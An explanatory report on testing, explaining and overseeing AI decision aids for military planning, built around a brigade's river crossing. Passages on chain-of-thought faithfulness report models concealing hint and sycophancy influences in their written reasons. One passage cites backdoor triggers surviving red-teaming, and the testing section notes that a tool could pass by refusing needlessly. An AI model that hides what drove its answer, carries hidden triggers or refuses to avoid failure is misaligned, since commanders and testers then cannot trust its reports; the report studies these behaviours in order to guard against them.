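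Accountability doesn't make an adviser right, and an honest officer with her career at stake may be just as wrong as the software about whether there are launchers in a wood. If an army had good evidence that a tool identified launchers in woodland far more accurately than its intelligence officers did, a commander who ignored the tool only because nobody could punish it would be risking lives to have someone to blame. At present, few headquarters are likely to have evidence that good, especially about plans, so their commanders have better reasons than accountability to prefer an officer they know.

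A staff could combine the two by having an officer present the tool's output as part of her own advice and take responsibility for what she says about it. In the first version of the strike, this would probably have worked, because she would have wanted the drone to look at the woods before she vouched for the launchers. In the third, she could not honestly vouch for them, but she could say that the tool had flagged 12 launchers, that she couldn't confirm any of them, and that only about a quarter of its flags had been right even in familiar terrain. The commander could still order the attack, but could not claim afterwards that the staff had said the launchers were there.

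## Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An officer who vouches for a tool's output needs a way to find out what it is based on. Developers offer several kinds of explanation, from bar charts of influential inputs to written reasons. Most of these describe the tool rather than the battlefield, so they may show why the software recommended a particular crossing without showing whether it is a good place to cross. They are most useful when they lead the officer to a claim that somebody can check.

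### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This is easy for the simple planning aid that scored the two sites on width, road access and concealment, and put north ahead by 0.18. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the sites:

- width: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.20
- road access: 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = +0.12
- concealment: 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.14

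The three add up to 0.18, and an officer can see that the narrow river did most to put north ahead.

In a neural network, the effect of one input may depend on all the others, so its contribution can't be calculated by multiplying it by a single weight. A common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. For images, attribution methods often produce a heatmap that colours the areas with the most effect on the label. A heatmap could have shown that the classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies.

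The size of each contribution depends on what the software compares the input with. Width adds 0.20 when the comparison is the southern site, but nothing when it is another site where the river is just as narrow. Someone who doesn't know which comparison the software used can't interpret the bar chart. A heatmap is also hard to interpret, because a bright patch over the trees may mean that the classifier responded to a launcher's outline or to a shadow.

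Attribution also does not distinguish false inputs from true ones. If the 12 launchers in the southern woods had the longest bar, the staff would learn that the recommendation depended on them, but not whether the launchers were there.

### What would reverse the recommendation

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the output. In the planning aid, south would overtake north if north's road score fell from 0.8 to below 0.2, or if its width score fell from 0.9 to below 0.54. This suits the way staffs argue, because the commander can ask an engineer whether last night's rain could have damaged the road that badly.

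With a more complex tool, the software has to alter the inputs and run the model again, and the explanation depends heavily on which inputs it alters. Suppose the tool has counted 12 launchers in the southern woods and recommends north whenever it counts at least four. Deleting any one launcher leaves 11, so the recommendation stays the same. Testing the launchers one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered, although deleting nine together would reverse the recommendation. The staff should ask about groups of inputs that could all be wrong for the same reason, such as every label from one classifier.

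Some counterfactuals describe situations that can't occur. For example, if a river rose by half a metre, its current would usually be faster and its banks softer. A program that raises the water level and changes nothing else tests the model on unrealistic conditions, for which the model's answer may be unreliable.

### Source links and hard limits

Links to source reports are less sophisticated but probably more useful to a staff in a hurry. An officer who clicks on a launcher symbol can see at once, for example, that it is based on a two-day-old image and a classifier's label, with no human report. In the case of the Chinese ship, a link from the finished intelligence report to the analyst's chatbot conversation might have raised doubts before the aircraft took off.

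A link shows only that a document exists, so someone must still open it to see whether it supports the claim. Six links may lead to six reports that all repeat one intercepted message, and the tool will not link to reports it overlooked. At Minab, a link to the target database would have led to an entry listing the school's site as a naval facility. The staff would also have needed the date of the observation behind the entry.

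Automatic checks reject any plan that breaks a hard limit, such as a bridge's rated load or the fuel available. A separate, conventional program should run these checks, rather than a language model instructed to respect the limits. Price and colleagues put operational rules into the prompt of their planning assistant, but it sometimes did not follow them.

A pass can mislead if the program leaves out a factor, such as the weather for the infrared weapon, or if the limit is wrong. For example, the program may take the available fuel from yesterday's report even though a supply truck has burned since then.

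*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that combines a language model with conventional software. The model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer, so the written steps are certain to be the ones that produced it. This would suit a fuel estimate or a timetable. It doesn't extend to open-ended judgements, and if the model mistranslates the question, the program will run correctly but give the wrong answer.

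### A language model's written reasons

A language model's explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A true explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model may justify a northern route by correctly describing the road as good, when it recommended that route because the commander's message favored it.

An AI assistant's explanation can come from a model that did not make the suggestion, as in the assistant that Price and colleagues built. One OpenAI model wrote the overall plan, another turned it into next steps, and a third answered users' questions. When a user asked why the assistant had suggested something, the third model reconstructed the reason from the other two models' outputs and the conversation so far.

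Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, looks more promising because it can affect the answer. Researchers often test its faithfulness with hints.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. He tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Newer models may do better, but rates vary so much that an army would need a figure for the exact model it uses.

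The most relevant hints for a headquarters are the sycophantic ones, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. When these hints changed the answer, Young's models acknowledged them in 53.9% of cases. If the same rate held for planning, and a commander's stated preference for the north changed the recommendation, the reasons given would not mention that influence almost half the time.

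Officers may also see the less informative part of the text. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but in the final answer in only about 28.6%. Counting keywords is a crude method, though the gap is large. A product that shows only a polished answer could be removing most of the evidence that something had influenced the model.

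These results come from exam questions with planted hints, which are very different from a brigade's plan. The percentages also depend on who or what does the scoring. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the answer is fixed. A step-by-step fuel calculation is therefore probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer than a paragraph defending a preference the model could have produced immediately. Longer reasoning is not a sign of faithfulness, since Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning.

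Testers can investigate this before a headquarters receives the tool. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed: asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. For example, if a column has 12,000 litres of fuel and the model calculates that it needs 10,800, testers could change the requirement in the reasoning to 18,000 and let the model continue. If the plan doesn't change, it probably depended little on the calculation.

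The staff can best use a model's written reasons as a list of claims to check. An engineer can test the claim that a river's northern bank is firm, even if that claim had no effect on the model's answer. But the staff can't check an influence that the model left out, and that influence may have decided the answer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for every possible label, and its developers have 99 correctly labelled images that they didn't use in training.

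1. They choose an acceptable error rate, α. Here it is 0.1, or 10%.
2. For each of the 99 images, they subtract the correct label's score from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
3. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of images. Here that is the 90th. Suppose its value, *q*, is 0.75.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score, subtracted from 1, is no more than *q*. In this case, that means every label scoring at least 0.25.

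An object that scores 0.55 for launcher, 0.35 for truck and 0.10 for tractor would get the set {launcher, truck}. The guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

where *X* is the new image, *C*(*X*) is the set of labels and *Y* is the correct label. It holds if the new image and the 99 are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and any of them could equally well have been the new one. If all 100 results were sorted together, the new one would then be equally likely to land in any position, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

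The guarantee doesn't require a transparent or well-calibrated classifier. A poor classifier will produce longer sets, which an officer can easily understand as a warning. For example, the set {launcher, truck} means that the tool can't distinguish which of the two the object is.

Images from the southern woods violate the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the shadows there lower the scores, so that only 60% of objects get at least 0.25 for their correct label. The sets will then contain the right label 60% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%, because *q* came from the old images. The sets won't necessarily get longer. If the classifier scores a tractor 0.9 for launcher, the officer will see {launcher} and no sign of doubt. Statisticians can correct for some shifts if they know how the inputs have changed, or can adjust *q* as correct answers come in. The staff is unlikely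 to have that knowledge or those answers on the first night in new terrain.

Even in familiar terrain, the 90% is an average over all objects. If only 2% of vehicles are launchers, a tool's sets could include the right label for 92% of the other vehicles and for none of the launchers, and still reach 90% overall. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate *q* for launchers, but a useful 90% guarantee then needs at least nine correctly labelled launchers, and preferably many more. The guarantee also does not apply to cases the staff selects. If an officer acts only on objects marked {launcher}, far fewer than 90% of them may be launchers.

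Conformal prediction can also give ranges for quantities, such as a crossing time of four to seven hours, if the army has enough records of similar crossings. It can't do the same for the choice between the northern and southern crossings, because nobody has a collection of past battles labelled with the crossing that would have been better.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

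The US military has a long history with explainable AI. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, the term "Explainable AI" was coined for an Army command-training system. Its explanations covered the task but not how the AI worked.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later funded a large programme to make machine-learning systems explain themselves. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's main experiment, in which people played a small StarCraft II game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. The explanations improved people's understanding of the helper and how well they performed with it. The team found no significant improvement in either without explanations. Practice may account for some of the gain if everyone went through the stages in that order. The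 players also had time to learn how the helper behaved, which is easier than deciding whether to believe a single recommendation about a river.

Civilian researchers found that explanations could also make people too trusting. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the problem with long written explanations is that people readily believe plausible ones without examining them closely.

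*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make users consider the evidence for themselves from those that help them understand the system and its reliability. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues supports the first kind. Measures that forced people to think, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people disliked the most effective designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. For example, a route drawn on a map makes an error easier to find, while a fluent paragraph may only make the answer more convincing. This difference between explanations may account for much of the disagreement between studies.

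The most useful recent evidence for armies comes from a defence-style task, though the participants were 131 students. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked the students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the aid showed only how it weighted these factors. In the other half, it also showed its calculations and the effects it expected from conditions such as terrain and traffic.

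| | Weights only | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| All decisions that were right | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The third row is calculated from the first two. Nearly all the improvement came from students accepting more of the good advice. They still followed more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the full explanation showed them the calculations that contained the errors. In practice missions without the aid, the same students had been right about 83% of the time, so the aid that displayed only its weights seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate.

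Half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time. Both figures were accurate, but the display brought no overall benefit. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" and only 64% of those marked "highly confident". Still, it was reasonable to trust the highly confident recommendations. Students made the right choice on about 88% of those missions, and would have scored 90% by always following the advice. On the "somewhat confident" missions they scored about 82%, compared with the 60% they would have scored by always following the advice. Their checking was therefore most useful when the aid was less confident, but a headquarters could only take advantage of this if the confidence figures stayed accurate after it moved.

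Confidence displays have worked better in other studies. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft followed bad advice less often when they could see the system's current confidence. The system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who always rejected that advice did well. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that showing how certain the AI was improved people's reliance on it, while written explanations made little difference.

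In a similar vehicle-choice experiment with 142 students, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) found that recommendations made people faster and more accurate but worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong. Hiding the recommendation isn't an obvious solution, because the extra information significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. A staff could study the information before seeing the recommendation, but the experiment didn't test that order.

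*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same imbalance when it compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the software broke it down by type of input. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

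The studies closest to military practice don't show that explanations help people catch errors. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, the explanations that reduced Israeli personnel's aversion to the AI also made them more thoughtful in evaluating its recommendations, but the abstract gives no figures for errors caught. Price and colleagues tested an assistant that gave its reasons when asked. The ten participants, employees of the company that built it, used it little, and it didn't measurably improve how they dealt with threats to a guarded site. They had no military experience, and ten people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the assistant also distracted them, especially in the scenario with 14 threats instead of five.

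More explanation can therefore be worse than less. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, reports that showing several types of explanation at once can increase mental workload. If a planning tool displayed a heatmap, a counterfactual, a prediction set and three paragraphs of reasons for every option, the staff might have no time left to call the engineers.

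### Should armies require explanations?

The ICRC argues for requiring explanations and displays of uncertainty on legal grounds. Humans must make the legal judgements in an attack, so the ICRC wants design measures and technical standards that ensure users can "understand and challenge" a system's outputs. It suggests letting users compare an output with another source of information and giving them time to think. *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay by Klaus on the ICRC's blog, makes the more practical argument that a staff that can't see why a system proposed a course of action may be unable to find and correct its mistakes. Klaus also expects fast tools to create peer pressure against officers who want to slow down and verify the results. Explanations are of little use to officers who are under pressure not to spend time reading them.

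US defence directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, says that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". An officer could meet that standard through training, without being able to explain any particular recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to extend it to them and to keep readable records of the systems' reasoning. They also suggest buying only systems that produce faithful reasoning and whose suppliers declare the limits of what people can interpret.

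Wood, who would base trust on testing and familiarity, argues that a system with explanations may be just as opaque as one without, because its users must also decide whether to trust the explanations. If they catch the system giving a wrong or misleading explanation, they may trust it less than a system that gives none. An explanation that sounds right could also falsely reassure an experienced handler who would otherwise have sensed that something was wrong.

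He does accept that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, and that a record of the system's processes could help people find mistakes. A strict rule could also exclude the surprising plans that Simpson values. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the methods behind the most original AI strategies often make those strategies opaque to people.

The experiments support Wood's doubts about explanations more than they support his alternative, months of familiarity, because none of them compared the two. They also don't count against everything the ICRC asks for. Comparing an output with a second source is a way to check whether the output is true, and it works even when nobody understands the model. Pfaff likewise considers transparency an insufficient standard for these systems.

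It would therefore be best to require tools to show evidence and assumptions that a staff can check. Every symbol on a map could carry the date and source of the observation, and every plan could list the limits the software had tested. Officers could also switch off any input and run the tool again. An army can confirm that a product has these features before buying it. A contract that demanded "faithful" reasoning would be much harder to enforce, because Young's three scoring methods would give different answers about which products complied.

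### What each method would show at the river

| Method | Claim it would help the staff check | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | The bridge will carry the heaviest vehicle, and the column has enough fuel | Whether the load rating and fuel report are still correct |
| Source links | There are launchers in the southern woods | Anything that no report mentions |
| Feature attribution | The narrow river and good road are the main reasons for choosing north | Whether the inputs that mattered most are true |
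| Counterfactuals | North would still be better without the launchers | How the tool behaves in situations unlike its training data |
| Conformal prediction | A flagged object is a launcher and not a tractor | Everything, if the woods differ too much from the calibration images |
| Written reasons | Whatever they state, such as that the northern bank is firm | Influences that the model left out |

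None of these methods would show whether the tool's 85% confidence is justified, because that depends on the tool's past record. They also wouldn't show what the enemy expects, although the staff could at least use links to find the reports behind a guess about it.

The counterfactual would have made the most difference that night. An officer who deleted all 12 launchers and ran the tool again would have found within minutes that the recommendation depended on them, and the links would have led her to a classifier's labels on two-day-old images. The brigade could then have sent its one patrol to the southern woods instead of the northern bank. If the patrol had found tractors instead of launchers, the staff could have corrected the map, though they would still have had to argue about which crossing was better.

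## Testing and assurance before and during use

Before the brigade reaches the river, someone has to test the river tool to establish whether its 85% can be believed. They then have to keep that evidence current as the tool, the enemy and the terrain change. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, sets out most of the steps and covers tools that develop courses of action.

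### Permitted use and conditions

Testers can't begin until somebody has written down what the tool is for and the conditions in which it should work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. JSP 936 requires project teams to define them, and suggests limits of place, time and function. For the river tool, they might be:

- Use: comparing crossing sites for a brigade, with an officer checking the result
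- Place: rivers up to 100 metres wide, in open or lightly wooded country
- Data: satellite images less than 24 hours old, and fuel and bridge reports less than six hours old
- Excluded: choosing targets

The brigade's images were two days old, so under these limits the tool should have withheld its ranking, and nobody would have seen the 85% figure. This is one of the simplest safeguards available, because the software only has to compare an image's date with a limit.

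CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staffs may use a tool, and adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. Commanders know their brigade's situation but must rely on testers to tell them the conditions in which the tool has worked. A commander should therefore be free to narrow the permitted conditions, but should have to record a reason for going beyond them.

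A general-purpose language model has no natural limits of this kind. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. An army could approve tasks instead of tools, allowing a model to summarise an incoming order but not to rank crossing sites. JSP 936 exempts common office software where the risk from its output is low. An officer who asks an office AI assistant to draft part of a crossing order puts the same software to a riskier use, so the exemption depends on officers noticing the change.

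### Testing the model, the whole system and the staff

The model is the easiest part to test, because software can run it thousands of times overnight. JSP 936 requires separate data for training, for the developers' tests and for verification by a separate team. Testers need to break results down by type of terrain and vehicle, because an average can hide failures in woodland, for example.

Testers also have to allow for how rare the target is. JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data. If half the vehicles in a test were launchers, about 95% of the classifier's flags would be correct, but a headquarters needs the figure for the 1,000 vehicles that included only 20 launchers, which is 27%.

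The next test covers the whole chain, from the images to the paragraph on the screen. It should run on the computers and networks that the headquarters will use. If it doesn't, JSP 936 requires the team to analyse the differences and deal with them.

The last test includes the staff. Where a tool replaces human planning, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts the argument that the risk of failure is no greater than when people did the work. This standard is fair, but applying it requires knowing how often people fail, so the trial needs a comparison staff working without the tool.

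A staff-college experiment with planted faults could compare planning with and without the tool. Two staffs of similar experience would each use the tool on half of the problems, in alternating order, so that practice doesn't favour the tool as it may have done in DASH-1. Experienced officers would score every plan without knowing whether the staff had used the tool.

Such a trial may have to be very large. Suppose unaided staffs produce an unworkable plan 20% of the time and the tool would halve that. The organisers would need about 200 plans from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. No army is likely to run 400 brigade planning exercises to test one piece of software.

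Better design reduces the number of trials needed. The *2025 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the testing of new weapons, recommends designed experiments and combining data from separate test events. A trial might vary the ground (open or wooded), the weather (dry or wet), the images (fresh or old), the enemy (with or without decoys) and the time allowed (six hours or two). That makes 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 can separate the effect of each condition and each pair of conditions, as long as combinations of three or more matter little. Small trials can also expose gross faults. A single wargame revealed that Donovan's plan had ignored limited resources.

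After these trials, a headquarters can run the tool beside a staff that plans without it, first in exercises and then on operations, while keeping its recommendations from the commander. The tool then has to process real, disorderly reports, and its mistakes can't hurt anyone. Reviewers can't learn from this stage how officers would react to the recommendations. They also still can't see how the other crossing sites would have turned out, because the brigade will cross at only one, so they can score the tool's facts and arithmetic more easily than its choice of site.

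### Missing, false and deceptive data

A tool that works with good data may still fail dangerously with bad data. To check for this, testers can start with a problem the tool handles well, such as planning a river crossing, and then corrupt one piece of data at a time.

| Change to the problem | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Remove the fuel report | Ask for the figure and don't call any plan viable |
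| Make the images two days old | Withhold the ranking |
| Put inflatable launchers in the southern woods | Mark them as unconfirmed, and show how the ranking changes without them |
| Repeat one intercepted message in six reports | Count it as one source |
| Supply two different load ratings for the bridge | Show both, and use the lower until somebody resolves the conflict |

JSP 936 requires teams to define suitable responses to the unusual inputs they can reasonably expect, and to demonstrate that the tool responds that way. Testers should also count needless refusals, because a tool that never recommended anything would do well in every row of this table.

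Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend going further and testing tools in simulated "military ranges", under time pressure and in situations that could easily escalate. A red team, which plays the adversary, could then invent deceptions that the tool's designers hadn't considered. Even these tests can't rule out sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden triggers in a model can survive standard safety measures, including red teams' attempts to set them off. An army therefore also needs to know who has handled the model and its data, and JSP 936 requires a record of the data's origin from the point of collection.

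A common objection to testing military AI is that nobody can sample a future war. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, strengthens this objection for armies by describing the possible variations on land as practically infinite. It also cites critics who think that datasets large enough to make military AI predictable "often do not exist in the military realm". The article treats this variety as a reason for armies to use machine learning, since programmers can't write a rule for every case, and also as a reason for special rules governing its use.

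The objection defeats any claim that a tool will be right 85% of the time in the next war. It is much weaker against narrower claims, such as that a tool calculates fuel needs correctly, because fuel arithmetic is the same in every war. Testers also do not need a representative sample to find faults. If the tool counts one inflatable launcher as real, they have learned that it can mistake decoys for real weapons, whatever the next enemy does.

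Simulation can supply more test cases. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, published by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, suggests that armies might validate non-lethal decisions in a synthetic environment. But whether a decision is lethal is a poor guide to how much testing a tool needs. Choosing a crossing site kills nobody directly, yet the brigade could lose hundreds of soldiers if the choice is wrong.

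### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the river tool completes 300 trials without a failure. If *p* is its true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run of *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials in a row, and a worse tool has a smaller chance. If a tool passes all 300, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, they can estimate this limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

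| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and testers would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back below 1%. If the developers fix the fault and rerun the same 300 problems, a clean run proves very little because they now know the problems, so testers would need new ones.

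Test problems can easily fail to be independent. For example, the testers might have written only ten river problems and made 30 slight variations of each. If the tool tends to pass or fail all the variations of a problem together, it has in effect passed about ten independent trials, and its failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 270 trials were in open country and 30 in woodland, the failure rate in woodland could be almost 10%. The trials would provide no evidence about performance in snow. Testers can also count only the failures they can recognise, such as an overloaded bridge or an invented report. They would pass a plan that contained no such error but sent the brigade to the worse site.

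The calculation is therefore most useful for the parts of the tool whose outputs have a right answer. A tester can easily generate 3,000 fuel problems and have software mark them, which would support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. For the choice of site, even 30 properly judged cases would be hard to obtain, and they would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

### Monitoring, slowing down and stopping

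Testing establishes the conditions in which a tool has worked, so a headquarters in the field has to keep checking that those conditions still hold. JSP 936 requires monitoring of both the operating environment and the tool's performance, at a rate that suits the context. It also recommends that a subject-matter expert check any output that supports an important or risky decision.

During a war, a staff can seldom score whole plans, but it can watch for signs of trouble. The classifier's flags rose from 67 to 214 in a day when the unit moved. A headquarters could have decided beforehand to have analysts check 20 flags at random whenever the number more than doubled, and to suspend the classifier if two or fewer were real launchers. With the earlier figures, this rule would catch the degraded classifier about 77% of the time and wrongly suspend one still working as before about 4% of the time.

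Some warnings justify slowing the tool down rather than switching it off. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi (2026) proposes a "slow mode" that would require stronger evidence and make the software display its uncertainty. It is meant for crises between states, such as one over Taiwan, in which fast alerts might push leaders to raise readiness before they understood the other side's intentions. In a Strategist article, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), Turillazzi also proposes set points at which the system would defer to human review before anyone acted on a recommendation.

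A brigade could adapt slow mode so that the river tool lists the two sites without ranking them and requires a second source for any launcher that would reverse the choice. Turillazzi doesn't specify who would switch the mode on, which is the hardest part to design. A commander who has to do it by hand may not think of it in a crisis, when it matters. If it comes on automatically, an enemy could trigger it with a field of cheap rubber decoys and slow the brigade down. The safest arrangement is probably an automatic trigger that the commander can override, with a recorded reason.

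The rule for stopping use of a tool needs to be firmer. JSP 936 requires a team to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. For the river tool, the grounds for withdrawal might be any plan that breaks a hard limit without a warning, or any sign that an intruder has altered the tool's data.

Officers may rightly object that slowing down can be as dangerous as being wrong, since enemy artillery may come within range of the bridge while a patrol checks the woods. The two risks can be compared by estimating how often each would cause the crossing to fail. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the tool has chosen a site where the crossing will fail, and a 40-minute patrol would catch two-thirds of such mistakes in time to correct them. The patrol would then prevent a failure in about 10% of cases.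 The commander should send it if the delay would itself cause a failure in 3% of cases, but should cross now if the delay would cause a failure in 20%. Nobody will know these figures exactly, but a staff that considers only one of the two risks will always reach the same decision about whether to check.

### Retesting after an update

Test results apply only to the version tested. JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability while learning something else. It also requires proof that the model still performs after a substantial change to the system that runs it, such as a new processor or operating system.

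Comparing two versions problem by problem is more informative than comparing their total scores. If a new version corrects 12 failures and introduces five new ones, its score improves by seven. But all five new failures might involve rivers in flood, and those could matter more to the brigade than the 12 corrections combined.

Suppliers can release updates faster than officers can judge them. If each of 300 trials takes an officer half an hour to score, a full retest takes 150 hours, and retesting after every monthly update would be almost a full-time job for one officer. The problem can be made manageable, though not removed.

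- Software can repeat the tests that have right answers, such as fuel and bridge loads, after every update. Officers then need to score only a sample of plans, with a full trial for major changes.
- The army can keep the old version until the new one passes. This takes a contract that guarantees access to the old version, since a supplier may otherwise withdraw it.
- An urgent security repair can't wait for a trial. The army can install it at once and restrict the tool to its safest tasks until the testers catch up.

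If a supplier won't agree to any of this and changes its model every few weeks, an army can still use the model for drafting, but it has no sound basis for letting it rank crossing sites. JSP 936 supports refusing that use, because it forbids adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

The staff changes as well as the software, because trained officers leave and others replace them. CSET therefore recommends certifying units regularly and sharing their performance figures with data scientists and test experts.

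### Records, training and a fallback

An investigator who wants to know why a tool recommended a particular site will need to recreate what it did. Turillazzi proposes recording the model version and the assumptions behind each important output. A useful record would also include the data and its dates, the request, every warning shown, and what the officer thought before and after seeing the recommendation.

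CSET recommends that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to report incidents and harms, as military safety officers already do for accidents. These reports should cover users' mistakes as well as software faults. People will report their own mistakes only if they expect the army to learn from them. If every report leads to discipline, incidents will go unreported, and the records will make both the software and its users look more reliable than they are.

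Labels would also help. JSP 936 requires any document or image produced with AI to be clearly identified as such. A label on the report about the Chinese ship would have shown that a chatbot was involved.

CSET recommends examinations and formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential that training include unusual cases that stress the staff and make them go back to their older methods. Practising those methods is worthwhile even if the tool never fails, because a network can fail.

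Keeping a manual fallback conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying these tools, which is to save staff. AI Knowledge Tree's *Case Study*, a discussion aid created in collaboration with the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes a hypothetical system that recommends decisions to commanders, and a strike that kills civilians because the data on their movements was flawed. Its proposed safeguards include displaying uncertainty, offering alternative plans, requiring extra validation before an airstrike, and having independent examiners monitor the system. These are sensible, but the case study also counts freeing several staff officers' posts as a benefit. Those officers would have done the extra validation, and would have to plan by hand if the system stopped. With staff skills likely to fade as well, an army shouldn't cut the posts until a trial has shown that the smaller staff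 can do both jobs.

### An assurance case for the river tool

An assurance case sets out what an army claims about a tool, why it believes each claim and what evidence supports it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes this approach for US defence, with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests. The three phases are preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it while the system is in use.

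The overall claim for the river tool might be that a trained brigade staff can safely use it to help compare two crossing sites. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans respect bridge loads and fuel | A separate program rejects any plan that breaks a limit | 300 varied trials without a failure | A wrong load rating or an old fuel report |
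| Tonight's conditions are like those in the tests | Software compares tonight's data with the permitted conditions | 270 trials in open country and 30 in woodland, all with images less than 24 hours old | Older images, or unfamiliar terrain |
| Launcher symbols are reliable enough to affect the ranking | Analysts confirm any symbols that would reverse it | Analysts followed the procedure in two exercises | No second source before the decision |
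| The 85% means what it appears to mean | Judges found that about 85% of past recommendations at this level were sound | 170 of 200 exercise recommendations | New conditions, or judges who disagree with one another |
| The staff would notice a bad recommendation | Officers practise finding planted faults | They found 27 of 30 | A tired staff, missing specialists or less time |
| The brigade can choose a site without the tool | The staff rehearses with the tool off | A sound comparison of two sites in 90 minutes | Too few planners, or less than 90 minutes |

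On the night of the crossing, the first claim holds if the engineers and the supply officer confirm that their reports are current. The second fails because the images are two days old, and the third fails because nobody has confirmed the launchers in the southern woods. The fourth is unsupported because the record behind the 85% came from different conditions. The last holds if the planners are there, because the commander has two hours.

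The case therefore supports using the tool to check loads and fuel at both sites, but not to rank them. The staff should do the ranking themselves, starting at once. This result is much more useful than a certificate that the tool has passed its tests, because the commander learns which parts of the output to use tonight.

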